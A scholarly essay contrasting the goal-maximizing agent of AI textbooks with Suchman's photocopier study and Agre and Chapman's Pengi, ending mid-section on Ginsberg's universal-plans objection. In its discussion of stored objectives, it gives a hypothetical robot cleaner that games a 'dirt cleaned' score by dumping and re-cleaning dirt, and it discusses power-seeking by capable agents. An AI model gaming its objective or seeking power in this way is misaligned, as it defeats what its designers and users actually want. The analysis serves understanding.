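# Situated action and behavior-based robotics as critiques of the goal-maximizing agent

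## The goal-maximizing agent and what it assumes

Situated action and behavior-based robotics emerged as lines of research in the 1980s, the first in the study of how people work with machines and the second in robotics. Researchers in both argued that competent behavior need not come from a plan or an objective held inside the agent. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, watched people trying to use a photocopier and argued that they worked out their actions in response to the actual circumstances, using a plan as at most one resource among others. Philip Agre, an AI researcher at MIT, and David Chapman built a program that played a video game without planning, and Agre later traced the history of the word "planning" in AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist also at MIT, built mobile robots from layers of simple behaviors that ran in parallel, without a central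 world model or central control.

All three attacked a picture in which an agent has an objective and its intelligence consists in how well it serves that objective. The picture is older than AI and persisted after the 1980s. It also underlies a particular fear about advanced AI, that a very capable machine could skillfully pursue any objective. Whether the critics' arguments weaken that fear depends on what the picture assumes. It makes several assumptions, and some of them could hold without the others.

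### The rational agent

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A performance measure judges how well the agent acts by scoring the sequence of states the environment passes through. A rational agent always selects the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and the knowledge it started with. Because rationality depends on the expected score rather than the actual one, someone who crosses an empty street and is killed by a door falling from an airliner did not act irrationally. Nothing they had perceived gave them reason to wait.

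The performance measure belongs in the first place to the designer. But an agent can also carry a version of it inside, and the textbook's name for that internal version is a utility function: it gives each possible outcome a number according to how desirable the outcome is. Since actions seldom have certain results, the agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

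Here a is an action, s ranges over the possible outcomes, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent does a, and U(s) is the utility of s. EU(a) is the expected utility of a, and the rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A maximizer is an agent that takes the actions it expects to score highest on some objective.

Suppose an automated taxi must choose between the motorway and the back streets. The motorway is clear with probability 0.8 and otherwise jammed, while the back streets always get the passenger there slightly late. The designers score an on-time arrival at 100 points, a slightly late one at 75, and an arrival after a long jam at 20.

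EU(motorway) = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84

EU(back streets) = 1 × 75 = 75

The taxi takes the motorway. If the passenger has a flight to catch and the designers therefore change the score for a long jam to −100, the motorway's expected score drops to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) = 60, and the taxi takes the back streets. Its information about the traffic and its rule for choosing a route have not changed.

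*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the ideas behind this rule to the seventeenth century, when the theologian Antoine Arnauld advised maximizing the expected value of the outcome. It credits Daniel Bernoulli with replacing money with utility in the eighteenth. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent can be described as maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Their result justifies describing the agent's choices this way, but it doesn't specify what mechanism produced them.

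AI researchers adopted the rule as a recipe for building machines. Russell calls this recipe the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest", and he includes in it both programs that search for the best route to a goal and programs that learn from rewards. The model is still ordinary teaching material. For example, Helmert (2026), in an introductory course at the University of Basel, presents the rational agent and its performance measure as the framework that covers the variety of AI systems.

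### Plans

Much of the AI that Suchman, Agre and Brooks criticized made plans rather than calculating expected utilities. In this planning model, acting purposefully means making a plan, held in the actor's head or in the machine, and carrying it out.

The classic example is STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Its makers intended it for a mobile robot that, as Fikes and Nilsson recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), was to navigate and push objects around in several rooms. The program starts with a world model (here, a set of logical statements about where things are), a goal (another logical statement), and a set of operators. Each operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can do it, and its effects, which are given as a list of statements to delete from the world model and a list of statements to add.

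Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, worked through a small problem. The robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is that B should be at k and that C should not be at c. There are two operators:

- goto(x, y). Precondition: the robot is at x. Effects: delete "the robot is at x", add "the robot is at y".
- push(u, x, y). Precondition: object u and the robot are both at x. Effects: delete both of those statements, add "u is at y" and "the robot is at y".

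The resulting plan has three steps, and the table shows the position of everything after each.

| Step | Robot | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c |
| push(C, c, b) | b | b | b |
| push(B, b, k) | k | k | b |

STRIPS reaches this plan by working on differences. It first tries to prove that the goal already holds. When that fails, it looks for an operator whose effects would help complete the proof, and finds push. Pushing C requires the robot to be at c, so that becomes a subgoal, and goto(a, c) achieves it. The program leaves C's destination open until it plans the pushing of B, which requires the robot to be at b. It then chooses b as C's destination, so that moving C out of the way also brings the robot to where it must be to push B. All of this happens in the world model before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish the operator, which changes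 the model, from the routine that moves the robot.

A plan is therefore different from an objective. A plan is a course of action, while an objective is the standard for judging whether a course of action succeeds, and several plans can meet the same objective. The robot could have pushed C to a, gone from there to b, and then pushed B to k, which takes one more step but satisfies the goal just as well. An agent can keep its objective while discarding one plan after another. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) describes current AI agents as doing roughly this when they revise their plans and evaluate their progress against goals.

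An agent can also have something like a plan with no working objective behind it. In the textbook's account, the female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to drag the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. The sequence remains intact, but nothing in it detects that it is failing.

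STRIPS and the expected-utility rule also define objectives differently. A STRIPS goal is either satisfied or not, whereas a utility function grades outcomes and can weigh speed against safety, or a likely small success against an unlikely large one. Their similarity matters more here.

### An empty slot for the objective

In both designs the objective is a separate part that the designer fills in. If the goal in the STRIPS example is changed so that B and C should both be at a, the operators and search procedure stay the same, and the program looks for a plan as it did before. The textbook points out that an agent with an explicit utility function can likewise use a general-purpose algorithm that does not depend on the particular function. If the taxi's utility function assigns 100 points to a long jam and none to anything else, the motorway has an expected utility of 20 and the back streets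 0. The taxi therefore takes the motorway, and its calculation is still correct, although no passenger would accept the reason for the choice.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that simple models in the social sciences also take an agent's goals as given from outside, often as a utility function, and then derive what the agent would do. Dias Ferreira similarly criticizes early symbolic AI for treating the agent as able to deliberate once somebody else had posed the problem.

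The objective looks arbitrary because the machine's knowledge and reasoning are separate from it and do nothing to constrain it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory simply assumes that what an agent knows is independent of what it values. In living things, it argues, the two develop together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This seems to explain why the objective looks arbitrary, but it does not show that nobody could build an agent in which knowledge and values are separate. STRIPS is such an agent, though a very limited one.

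### What is possible and what is likely

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form. A final goal is something that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and does not imply wisdom or moral insight. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of maximizing the number of paperclips.

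The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for very complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says this in a footnote and adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, and his argument also begins with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

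The prediction that advanced AI will be a maximizer is a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. Someone can accept that a sand-counting superintelligence is possible and still think that no method people are likely to use would produce one, or that the machines people do build will not be organized around a single objective. Some writers argue that any sufficiently capable agent must become a maximizer, but that argument needs premises beyond the orthogonality thesis.

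Bostrom treats predicting a superintelligent agent's behavior as a further problem. He suggests that one might predict it from the competence of the agent's designers, from the human mind they modeled it on, or from the means that would serve almost any goal, such as staying in existence. The last approach has attracted the most attention, but it is less informative than it may appear. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but he doubts that it predicts much in general, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

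The distinction between possibility and prediction partly hurts and partly helps the critics of the 1980s. A robot that does its job without any stored goal is not a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, since the thesis does not require every competent machine to have one. But the robot can count against the prediction if it shows that a machine can be competent without maximizing.

### Three senses of "objective"

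How much it counts depends on which of at least three things one means by saying that a machine has an objective.

- A stored objective is a goal or scoring rule represented inside the system, which the system consults when it acts.
- A design objective is what the builders, or a training process, selected the system for, whether or not the system represents it.
- An ascribed objective is a goal that an observer attributes to the system in order to describe or predict its behavior.

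A robot vacuum cleaner shows how they can differ. The textbook describes a toy version in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. If the cleaner's square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise it moves to the other square. These rules are its whole program, so the cleaner is a reactive system, one that picks each action from its current inputs without first building a plan.

The design objective is a clean floor, measured as one point for each clean square at each time step over 1,000 steps. If clean squares stay clean and the sensors work, no other program has a higher expected score, so the cleaner is rational by the textbook's definition. Yet its program stores neither an objective nor a score, and Russell and Norvig remark that this rational agent "has no idea what its utility function is".

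An owner watching the machine may still say that it is trying to keep the floor clean, and this description is useful because it helps the owner predict what the machine will do when it meets dirt. Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. By that test there is no sharp line between agents and other things, and a robot can be an agent while it runs and stop being one when it is scrapped. The textbook makes the related claim that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function. That utility function is ascribed to the agent and need not correspond to any component inside it.

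One way to tell a stored objective from the others is to change what counts as success. If the designers now deduct a point for every move, the cleaner still shuttles between the two squares after both are clean. It earns one point per step instead of the two it could earn by standing still, so over 1,000 steps it loses about half of the available score. Someone must rewrite its rules to fix this. A cleaner that stored the scoring rule, and had a world model to predict the results of its moves, would need only the new scoring rule. This flexibility is the textbook's main argument, and a good one, for putting goals inside the machine.

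Storing an objective can also cause problems, though, because the stored objective may differ from what the designers want. If they want a clean floor but store "amount of dirt cleaned up", a maximizer can score highest by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The shuttling cleaner wastes electricity when circumstances change, but it will never start dumping dirt, because it does not search for ways to raise a score.

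Suchman, Agre and Brooks mainly deny the stored objective, along with the stored plan. In *Intelligence without reason*, Brooks (1991) rejects explicit representations of goals within the machine but says that systems built on his principles can have goals. The two claims use "goal" in different senses, so they don't contradict each other. The critics' denial also doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom says that a set of motivations may have to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent can be said to have them, but he also allows for highly intelligent systems so alien that they contain no clear counterpart to human beliefs and desires. A machine with no stored objective still has builders or a training process that selected it for something, possibly something the builders would regret, and its behavior may still be easiest to predict by ascribing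 a goal to it. What the critics' denial implies for these selected and ascribed objectives is a separate question, and the fear about advanced AI depends largely on the answer.

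## Suchman's study of people using a photocopier

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, examined the planning model by watching people use a large Xerox photocopier that engineers had designed around that model. As Suchman recalls in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded 2007 edition, Xerox advertised that anyone could work the copier by pressing a green button, but customers complained that it was too complicated. Some of her colleagues in Palo Alto tried to solve this by attaching a computer to coach the user. She filmed people using the coached copier and treated their difficulties as evidence about the model behind it. If purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan, a machine that has the right plan should be able to track what its user is doing.

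### How the help system chose its instructions

The designers called the coach an "expert help system". It controlled the copier and had its own video display. At the start of a session, the user filled in a form on the screen, stating whether the original was bound and on standard paper, how many copies they wanted, and whether the copies should be two-sided, stapled or reduced. The system recorded each answer in a field of a data structure called a job specification. It then matched the specification to a plan that the designers had written in advance, and displayed the plan a few instructions at a time. The designers assumed that users who were following the instructions were also following the plan.

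One job that recurs in the recordings is making two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets fed through its automatic document handler, so the job took two stages. Users first raised the handler, put the document on the glass underneath and copied it page by page to make a loose master copy. They then lowered the handler and fed the master copy through it to make the two-sided copies. The table shows how the program represented the first stage.

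| Step | What happens | What must already be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program sets the control panel | |
| 2 | The display tells the user to raise the handler | |
| 3 | The display tells the user to put the page on the glass and slide the document cover over it | |
| 4 | The copier gets ready | |
| 5 | The display tells the user to press Start | Panel set (if not, step 1); handler raised (if not, step 2); cover closed (if not, step 3); copier ready (if not, step 4) |
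| 6 | The copier finishes printing | Copier printing (if not, step 5) |

Whenever the copier's state changed, the program worked backwards through the steps, starting at step 6. If the copier was not printing, the program went to step 5 and checked the four conditions there. If a condition was unmet, the program went to the step that would satisfy it and displayed that step's instruction. STRIPS also reasoned backwards from a goal, but it did so to construct a plan. The copier's designers had already written the plan, and the program only had to find the user's place in it.

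This spared people instructions they no longer needed. One pair discovered after their first attempt that the original was larger than standard paper, so they went back to the form and asked for a reduction. The handler was still up and the cover still closed, so after setting the panel again, the program skipped steps 2 and 3 and displayed the instruction to press Start. One of the two had predicted this because she remembered the Start button from the first attempt. The program had no record of that attempt and could not detect whether a page was on the glass, but the closed cover was enough for it to give the right instruction.

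Later on the same tape, the same procedure produces the wrong instruction. The pair had finished their master copy and begun the two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order and they started again. They left the form as it was because they still wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, but they were now copying from a stack of loose sheets. The display showed an instruction to raise the handler and begin a new master copy. They tried to fool the program by opening and closing the handler, which failed, though opening and closing the document cover would have worked. They finally went back to the form and answered that the original was not bound.

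### Filming first-time users

Everyone in the recordings was using the help system for the first time. Suchman assigned them tasks that she had seen newcomers struggle with, then left them alone. She had already spent about twenty hours in offices watching people use the copier with written instructions, and was as confused as they were. This convinced her she needed videotape, which she and others could replay.

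Suchman's description of her method doesn't give the number of participants. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on. The participants were new to this machine, but not to technology in general. Some were eminent computer scientists, and *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* (Duguid, 2012) describes a film from her research in which one of the two baffled users is Allen Newell, a founder of AI.

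Her method came from conversation analysis, a field in which sociologists study recordings of ordinary talk to find out how speakers take turns and how they notice and repair misunderstandings. Conversation analysts had found, for example, that after a question people treat whatever comes next as an answer if they possibly can, and that they treat a silence as a failure to answer. To apply this to the copier, Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns:

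- what the users said and did that the machine could not register
- the actions that it did register
- what the machine displayed or did in response
- the designers' reason for that response

Only the middle two columns showed what was available to both the user and the machine. By comparing the outer two, Suchman could find the point where the users' understanding of the situation diverged from the designers' assumptions about it.

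Suchman found that people interpreted the display as they would a partner in conversation. They took a new instruction to mean that they had done the last action correctly, and no response to mean that they had not finished. If the same instruction came back, they assumed that they had to repeat the action or correct it.

The last of these expectations caused a lot of trouble. Several users, told to close the document cover, lowered the whole handler instead. This undid step 2, so the program returned to that step and displayed the instruction to raise the handler. In conversation, people don't normally send a partner back like this without saying so, and the users did not at first recognize what had happened. Some thought this was a new instruction, so they must have closed the right part. One woman thought she had to raise the handler because she had placed the document badly on the glass.

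### A false alarm

Another pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They filled in the form, and the display showed that they would first need to make an unbound copy. They put the first page on the glass, closed the cover and pressed Start. The copier delivered one sheet, and the display showed an instruction to slide the cover back and remove the original.

Up to this point they had done everything correctly. The sheet in the tray was the first page of their master copy. But one of them looked at it and said they were supposed to have five copies and had only one. They studied the display, and the other asked what to do next. The display still showed the instruction to slide back the cover.

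They should have done just that. They had mistaken an intermediate result for the final one, although the designers had written the opening explanation to prevent this. Their mistake was a false belief about the procedure and had not changed the copier's state, so the program had no problem to respond to. The users took its next instruction as a failure to deal with their problem.

The misunderstanding continued later on the same tape. After finishing the master copy, the users waited eleven seconds for the machine to produce the other four copies by itself. When it didn't, they supposed that they had to go through the whole procedure five times. They actually needed to lower the handler to reach the second stage. The instruction was on the screen, but it would have looked like tidying up to people who thought the job was nearly over.

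Their objective led them to see a problem. They wanted five copies, so they compared the number in the tray with five. This was a sensible check, but they made it too early. Suchman observes that people routinely judge how an action is going by the outcome they expect from it.

### An error that passes unnoticed

The opposite failure occurred with a simpler job, making four copies of a loose three-page document. The instruction on the display was to place all the originals in the handler, but the user put in only the first. Older copiers took one page at a time, and she showed no sign of having read the instruction.

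| What the copier could not register | What it registered | What the display showed next |
|---|---|---|
| The user has three pages and has loaded only the first | A document in the handler | Press Start |
| She means to copy page one and then go on to page two | Start pressed | The copies are made; remove the originals |
| She asks whether it made four of the first page, looks at the display and is satisfied | The document removed | Remove the copies from the tray |
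| She puts in page two | A document in the handler | Remove the originals |

Suchman calls this a garden path. The user makes her mistake in the first row, but the sensor detects only whether something is in the handler, so it can't distinguish one page from three. The displays that follow are brief enough to fit what she thinks is happening. Her question in the third row would have alerted any bystander who knew the copier. She looks to the screen for an answer, and the message that the copies were made seems to confirm what she thought.

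Even the last display did not make the error clear to her. She took "remove" to mean that she should move page one out of the way for page two, which she had just done. She now expected the copier to start, but the program would not continue until the handler was empty. The cause of the problem had occurred several steps earlier, so she had little chance of finding it.

*Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021) publishes a 1986 talk in which Suchman compared the copier with ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA kept people talking by concealing how little it understood. Weizenbaum saw that a program meant for useful conversation would instead have to reveal its misunderstandings so that the other party could correct them. The copier's display could not do this. A message such as "one page loaded, four copies made" might have been enough to reveal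 the misunderstanding to the woman with three pages.

### What the sensors missed

The copier could detect when its covers opened and closed, when paper entered or left its trays, and what users selected on the screen. Suchman compares this to watching someone through a keyhole. The copier could not detect how many pages there were, what was printed on them, what the users said, or which part they were about to grasp.

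The breakdowns count only partly against planning. The designers' assumption that users were carrying out the plan does belong to the planning model. But the program chose each instruction from the current state of the copier, much as a reactive system would, rather than following the plan regardless of events, although the designers had written the possible steps beforehand. So some of its failures were failures of sensing or memory, and better equipment could have prevented them. A page counter might have detected the garden path. Suchman accepts that a test for more than one page is easy to imagine, but adds that other versions of the same problem would be harder to test for. To help the pair who had finished their master copy, the program only needed to record that the copy existed.

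The false alarm is better evidence for Suchman's argument. Perfect sensors on the copier would have correctly shown that nothing was wrong. To help that pair of users, the program would have had to detect that they were puzzled and infer what they believed about the procedure. Its plan described only what a user should do at each point, and no designer could have listed everything a user might think was happening.

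### Plans as resources

From cases like these Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action but do not control it: they "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will see it, and the map is useful only to someone who can match it to the terrain. A shopping list similarly specifies what should be in the basket at the end, but not which aisle to take first or how to choose between two brands of butter.

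The instructions on the copier's display had the same gap. "Slide the document cover left" was correct, but it did not tell people which part was the document cover. Some found out by pulling at a part that would not slide. More detailed instructions would help, but each added detail needs interpreting too. On this view, the vagueness of plans is not a defect, because nobody can know in advance the circumstances in which they will have to act.

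Many readers took Suchman to be saying that people do not plan. Duguid attributes this reading to the AI researchers Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, among others, and objects that she wanted to explain how people use plans. Suchman (1995) complained of being read even more crudely, as claiming that all generalization is impossible, which would refute itself. In her 2021 afterword, she corrects a more plausible misreading, that situated action begins where the plan breaks down. She holds that people need situated action even when everything goes according to plan, because no plan fully specifies its own execution. The same would apply to a plan that a language-model agent writes for itself before starting work.

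The recordings show in detail how people can go wrong with correct instructions, and a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that this happens. The recordings don't show how often it happens, because Suchman picked tasks she knew to be troublesome and had no comparison group. In the 2007 edition, she describes the work as a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry, better understood as a study of people following instructions than of how they use machines in ordinary work.

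The study is also limited because the plan in these sessions belonged to the designers, and the users had to work it out from the display. The recordings are therefore direct evidence about people following somebody else's plan, and about a machine's attempt to attribute that plan to its user, but only indirect evidence about people acting on their own plans. A defender of the planning model could argue that a practiced operator has learned the plan and simply runs it. Suchman chose novices because she thought they made visible the interpretation that experienced users do without noticing. She may well be right, but recordings of novices can't show whether experienced users do this.

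In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Suchman maintained that her argument still held and that there had been notably little progress toward machines capable of social interaction. If a user tells a present-day chatbot that there should be five copies but there is only one, it can explain that the single sheet belongs to the master copy. Machines can now use what people say to them, so her estimate of what machines can do looks too low. Her point about plans is less affected, because users given this explanation would still have to find the document cover.

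### Two navigators and their objectives

The 1985 report opens with the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin's contrast between two ways of crossing the sea, as summarized by Gerald Berreman, who supervised the thesis. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it, and if something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before acting. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off toward an island and steers by the wind, waves, current, stars and birds as he meets them. He can point to his objective at any moment but cannot describe his course.

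Suchman argues that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, including that of the European navigator, who has a chart but must still steer the ship himself. The Trukese navigator is a good example of someone acting without a plan, but he does have an objective. It stays the same throughout the voyage, and everything he does serves it. He can point toward an island that is still below the horizon, so he must also be keeping track of where it lies. Gladwin wrote that the Trukese sail without any planning unless the intention to reach a particular island counts as a plan. That intention is an objective rather than a plan, if one distinguishes the two.

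A maximizer could also sail without plotting a course, because it can apply the expected-utility rule afresh at every moment. A taxi that recalculated its path at each junction would have no fixed route, but it would be maximizing just as thoroughly. So competent agents may still need stored objectives even if they can do without stored plans.

The photocopier sessions could not have shown this either, because Suchman gave the participants their objectives when she gave them their tasks. Some of her claims about goals elsewhere in the report rest on other evidence. One is that people often discover what they want only when they come across it, and then describe their earlier actions as having aimed at it. This seems true of some of life, such as a conversation that turns into a friendship, but much less true of someone who needs five copies. Another is that naming a goal explains little about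 what a person does. She takes an example from the AI researcher James Allen, in which someone turns on a light by flipping a switch, tightening a bulb or, in an old house, hitting the wall. The person has the same goal each time, but that goal explains little of the skill, which lies in seeing which action the circumstances call for.

Suchman's strongest material on objectives concerns the ones that observers ascribe. She describes an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students ask a counselor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counselor's answers were random, but the students found coherent advice in them. When two answers conflicted, they decided that the counselor had learned more in the meantime or had some deeper purpose. People can evidently find an intention behind behavior that has none, so the fact that they can easily ascribe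 an objective to a machine is weak evidence that the machine stores one. Predicting behavior is a harder test. The students could make sense of each answer after hearing it, but they could not have predicted the next one better than chance because the answers were random.

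## Pengi, a program that plays a video game without planning

Philip Agre and David Chapman, then graduate students at MIT, built Pengi to show how far an agent could get by improvising. As a program, it was easier to inspect than the people who used Suchman's copier, whose purposes nobody could look inside them to see. Agre and Chapman presented it in *Pengi* (1987) as capable of "apparently planful activity" without explicit models of the world. Chapman wrote most of the code, and the fullest account is Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988).

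### The game and the machinery

Pengi plays Pengo, an arcade game in which the player steers a penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes. Bees can kill the penguin by stinging it at close range or by kicking an ice cube into it. The penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. A kicked cube slides along its row or column and stops if it hits another cube. The bees tend to fly toward the penguin but change direction at random every few seconds. They kick a cube at the penguin whenever they are in position, but they don't maneuver to get there.

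Plans quickly become outdated in this game. While the penguin is getting into position behind a cube, the bee it is after may fly off, or another bee may arrive and kick the cube away. But killing a bee often takes several moves, so a player without tactics will spend the whole game dodging.

Pengi consists of a visual system, a central network and a very simple motor system. The central network is a fixed circuit of several hundred logic gates. It has no memory of its own, so its outputs depend only on its current inputs. On each clock tick, it receives results from the visual system and sends three bits that set the joystick and the kick button. It also sends the visual system its requests for the next tick.

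The visual system has about twenty operations. One finds a moving object near a given point, another tests whether two things are lined up, and a third tests whether the space between them is empty. Many operations use markers, which work like fingers held on a picture. Pengi has six markers, and a marker on a moving object moves with it.

Agre and Chapman took the markers from the vision researcher Shimon Ullman, who proposed that people see spatial relations by running "visual routines", sequences of simple operations. Ullman's routines resemble small computer programs, but Pengi stores no such sequences. At each tick, the network's current inputs determine which operations run, and an observer can recognize a routine in the resulting sequence.

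The markers hold most of Pengi's memory. The network also receives the visual results from the previous tick. Without them, when an operation returned its result, the network couldn't determine what it had been using that operation for.

Different parts of the network often propose conflicting actions. One part may need an operation to look for bees while another needs it to look for the penguin. The builders handled these conflicts by attaching objections to proposals. They could specify a condition that blocks an action, or declare that one action overrides another. The network carries out any proposal that no objection rules out.

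Agre had worked out this scheme in an earlier program called RA, which moved blocks in a simulated world. RA reasoned afresh about what to do at every moment, and it saved time by keeping a record of its earlier reasoning. The hardest part of designing Pengi was handling competition for the visual operations. Sometimes the builders gave up on arbitration and supplied two copies of the same operation.

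### Deictic representation

A conventional program for playing Pengo would give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and track its location. Pengi instead identifies objects by their relation to the penguin and their role in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee I am attacking" or "the ice cube I am kicking". Agre calls this deictic representation. "The bee that is chasing me" may refer to different bees at different times, but the right response is the same.

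This gives Pengi a simple way to generalize. A program that names every bee needs general rules with variables, plus a way to match the variables to individual bees. Pengi needs neither, because it never distinguishes between two bees that play the same role. Agre compares this to knowing what to do when the cup you are drinking from is empty. That knowledge applies to Tuesday's cup as well as Monday's, and you don't have to notice that the cups are different.

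One drawback is that the agent can fail to notice when one object plays two roles. Agre once used his coffee mug to hold down a newspaper in a breeze, then picked up the mug to take a sip, and the newspaper started to blow away. Pengi would also have trouble keeping track of a particular bee that was especially dangerous, though Agre replies that human players find this nearly impossible too. He accepts that proper names are sometimes useful, but regards them as a complicated part of language rather than the basis of all representation.

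The English phrases are labels for people reading about the program, and Pengi itself does not use them. A bee is "the bee I am attacking" because a certain marker is on it and the wiring moves the penguin based on that marker.

### From perception to a kicked ice cube

Agre's thesis works through an example in which a bee and an ice cube are in the same row, and the penguin is below that row on the far side of the cube. Marker 0 has been on the penguin since the first tick of the game. Marker 2 keeps jumping between moving objects near the penguin. When it lands on a bee closer than the one Pengi is dealing with, marker 1 moves to the new bee. Meanwhile, Pengi uses marker 3 to test nearby ice cubes as possible projectiles.

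A cube qualifies if nothing lies between it and the bee and it isn't already sliding. However, the network rejects a cube if the bee is heading toward it and is closer to it than the penguin is, because the bee might kick it first. Once marker 3 is on a suitable cube, a few conditions determine what the penguin does next.

| What the visual system reports | What the network proposes |
|---|---|
| The penguin is not lined up with the cube | Move up, into the cube's row |
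| The penguin is lined up with the cube | Move along the row toward the cube |
| The penguin is next to the cube | Kick |

The cube slides along the row and kills the bee, if the bee is still there.

Pengi's network checks all the conditions in the table continually. Pengi does not store the order of the rows or keep track of which one it has reached, so the table is not a three-step plan, though it looks like one. If the bee flies out of line, the attack stops. If a more dangerous bee turns up, marker 1 moves to it, and Pengi may come back to the original attack later. Sometimes the action is too fast for Pengi to check every bee with marker 2, and a bee can sneak up behind the penguin and sting it.

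Pengi's best trick is for attacking a bee that isn't lined up with any cube. The penguin kicks one cube so that it slides into another and stops in line with the bee, then walks around the first cube and kicks it at the bee. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares this with a planner that would write down four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go around it, kick it again. The planner would make the last kick because it had reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a cube is now lined up with a bee. Pengi would do the same if the cube had got there by accident.

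The last kick is easy to explain in this way. The first is harder to explain because it achieves nothing by itself. Pengi makes it because the visual system can check that the path is clear and that the second cube will stop the first, and because the builders had wired this configuration to a kick. So some of the looking ahead happens while Pengi plays, but the builders worked out why the trick works before the game began.

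### Where the objective is

Pengi does not score outcomes. Its network does rank bees, giving dangerous ones priority over vulnerable ones that are flying away. This ordering puts staying alive ahead of killing bees, but the network does not represent survival as a goal or estimate its probability. It has no equivalent of the goal statement in STRIPS or the utility function in a maximizer.

Yet Agre and Chapman say that Pengi's activity is directed toward goals, including killing certain bees, avoiding others and winning the game. This is correct if it refers to the design objective, since they studied which moves tend to win and built the network to make them. Pengi doesn't store this objective, but an observer can also ascribe it to Pengi and use it to predict that the penguin will go around behind a cube when a bee is on the other side.

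If the game instead awarded points for every bee still alive at the end, Pengi would carry on as before, like the robot vacuum cleaner with its fixed rules. It would keep kicking ice cubes at bees until somebody rewired it. Pengi has no separate place to specify an objective, because its purposes are built into its rules and even into the categories it uses to pick out objects.

Someone could use the same markers and visual operations to wire a network that walks the penguin into the path of every bee, so the design is not tied to sensible objectives. Agre and Chapman also reported that Pengi combined its routines in useful ways they had not anticipated, and that it regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it for.

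Agre and Chapman's evidence for how well Pengi played is informal. Agre judged it a slightly better player than himself, meaning that it won from time to time and usually put up a good fight, but he also called it a relative beginner. Chapman was an expert player, and some of his tactics were too subtle for the two of them to describe, let alone build into Pengi. Neither the thesis nor the 1988 paper gives a win rate or a comparison with a planning program. The visual system was also partly simulated, because it got its answers by reading the game's internal data instead of analyzing an image. Pengi shows that a small network can play a passable game if something else supplies reliable answers about what is on the screen.

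### Ginsberg's objection to universal plans

In 1989 the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that the approach could not, in general, work for harder tasks. He took the term "universal plan" from another researcher, Marcel Schoppers, and defined it as a function that assigns an action to every situation an agent might meet, so that the agent can look up its situation and act without further thought.

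The problem with a table of responses is the number of situations it must cover. If an agent has n yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings is possible, the table needs 2^n entries. Ten sensors require 1,024 entries, twenty require 1,048,576, and a hundred require about 1.3 × 10^30.

A circuit might be much smaller than the table it replaces, so Ginsberg also counted circuits. If the agent has a separate actions that it can switch on or off, then

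number of universal plans = (2^a)^(2^n)

number of circuits with g gates ≤ 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

The 16 is the number of different gates with two inputs. The other factor covers the wiring, since each gate input and each action must be connected to one of the g gates or n sensors. With twenty sensors and a single action, there are 2^1,048,576 universal plans but at most about 2^24,000 circuits with a thousand gates, so almost none of the plans fit into a circuit of that size. Ginsberg concluded that the expected number of gates needed grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

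His example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways, and a universal plan must specify an action for each.

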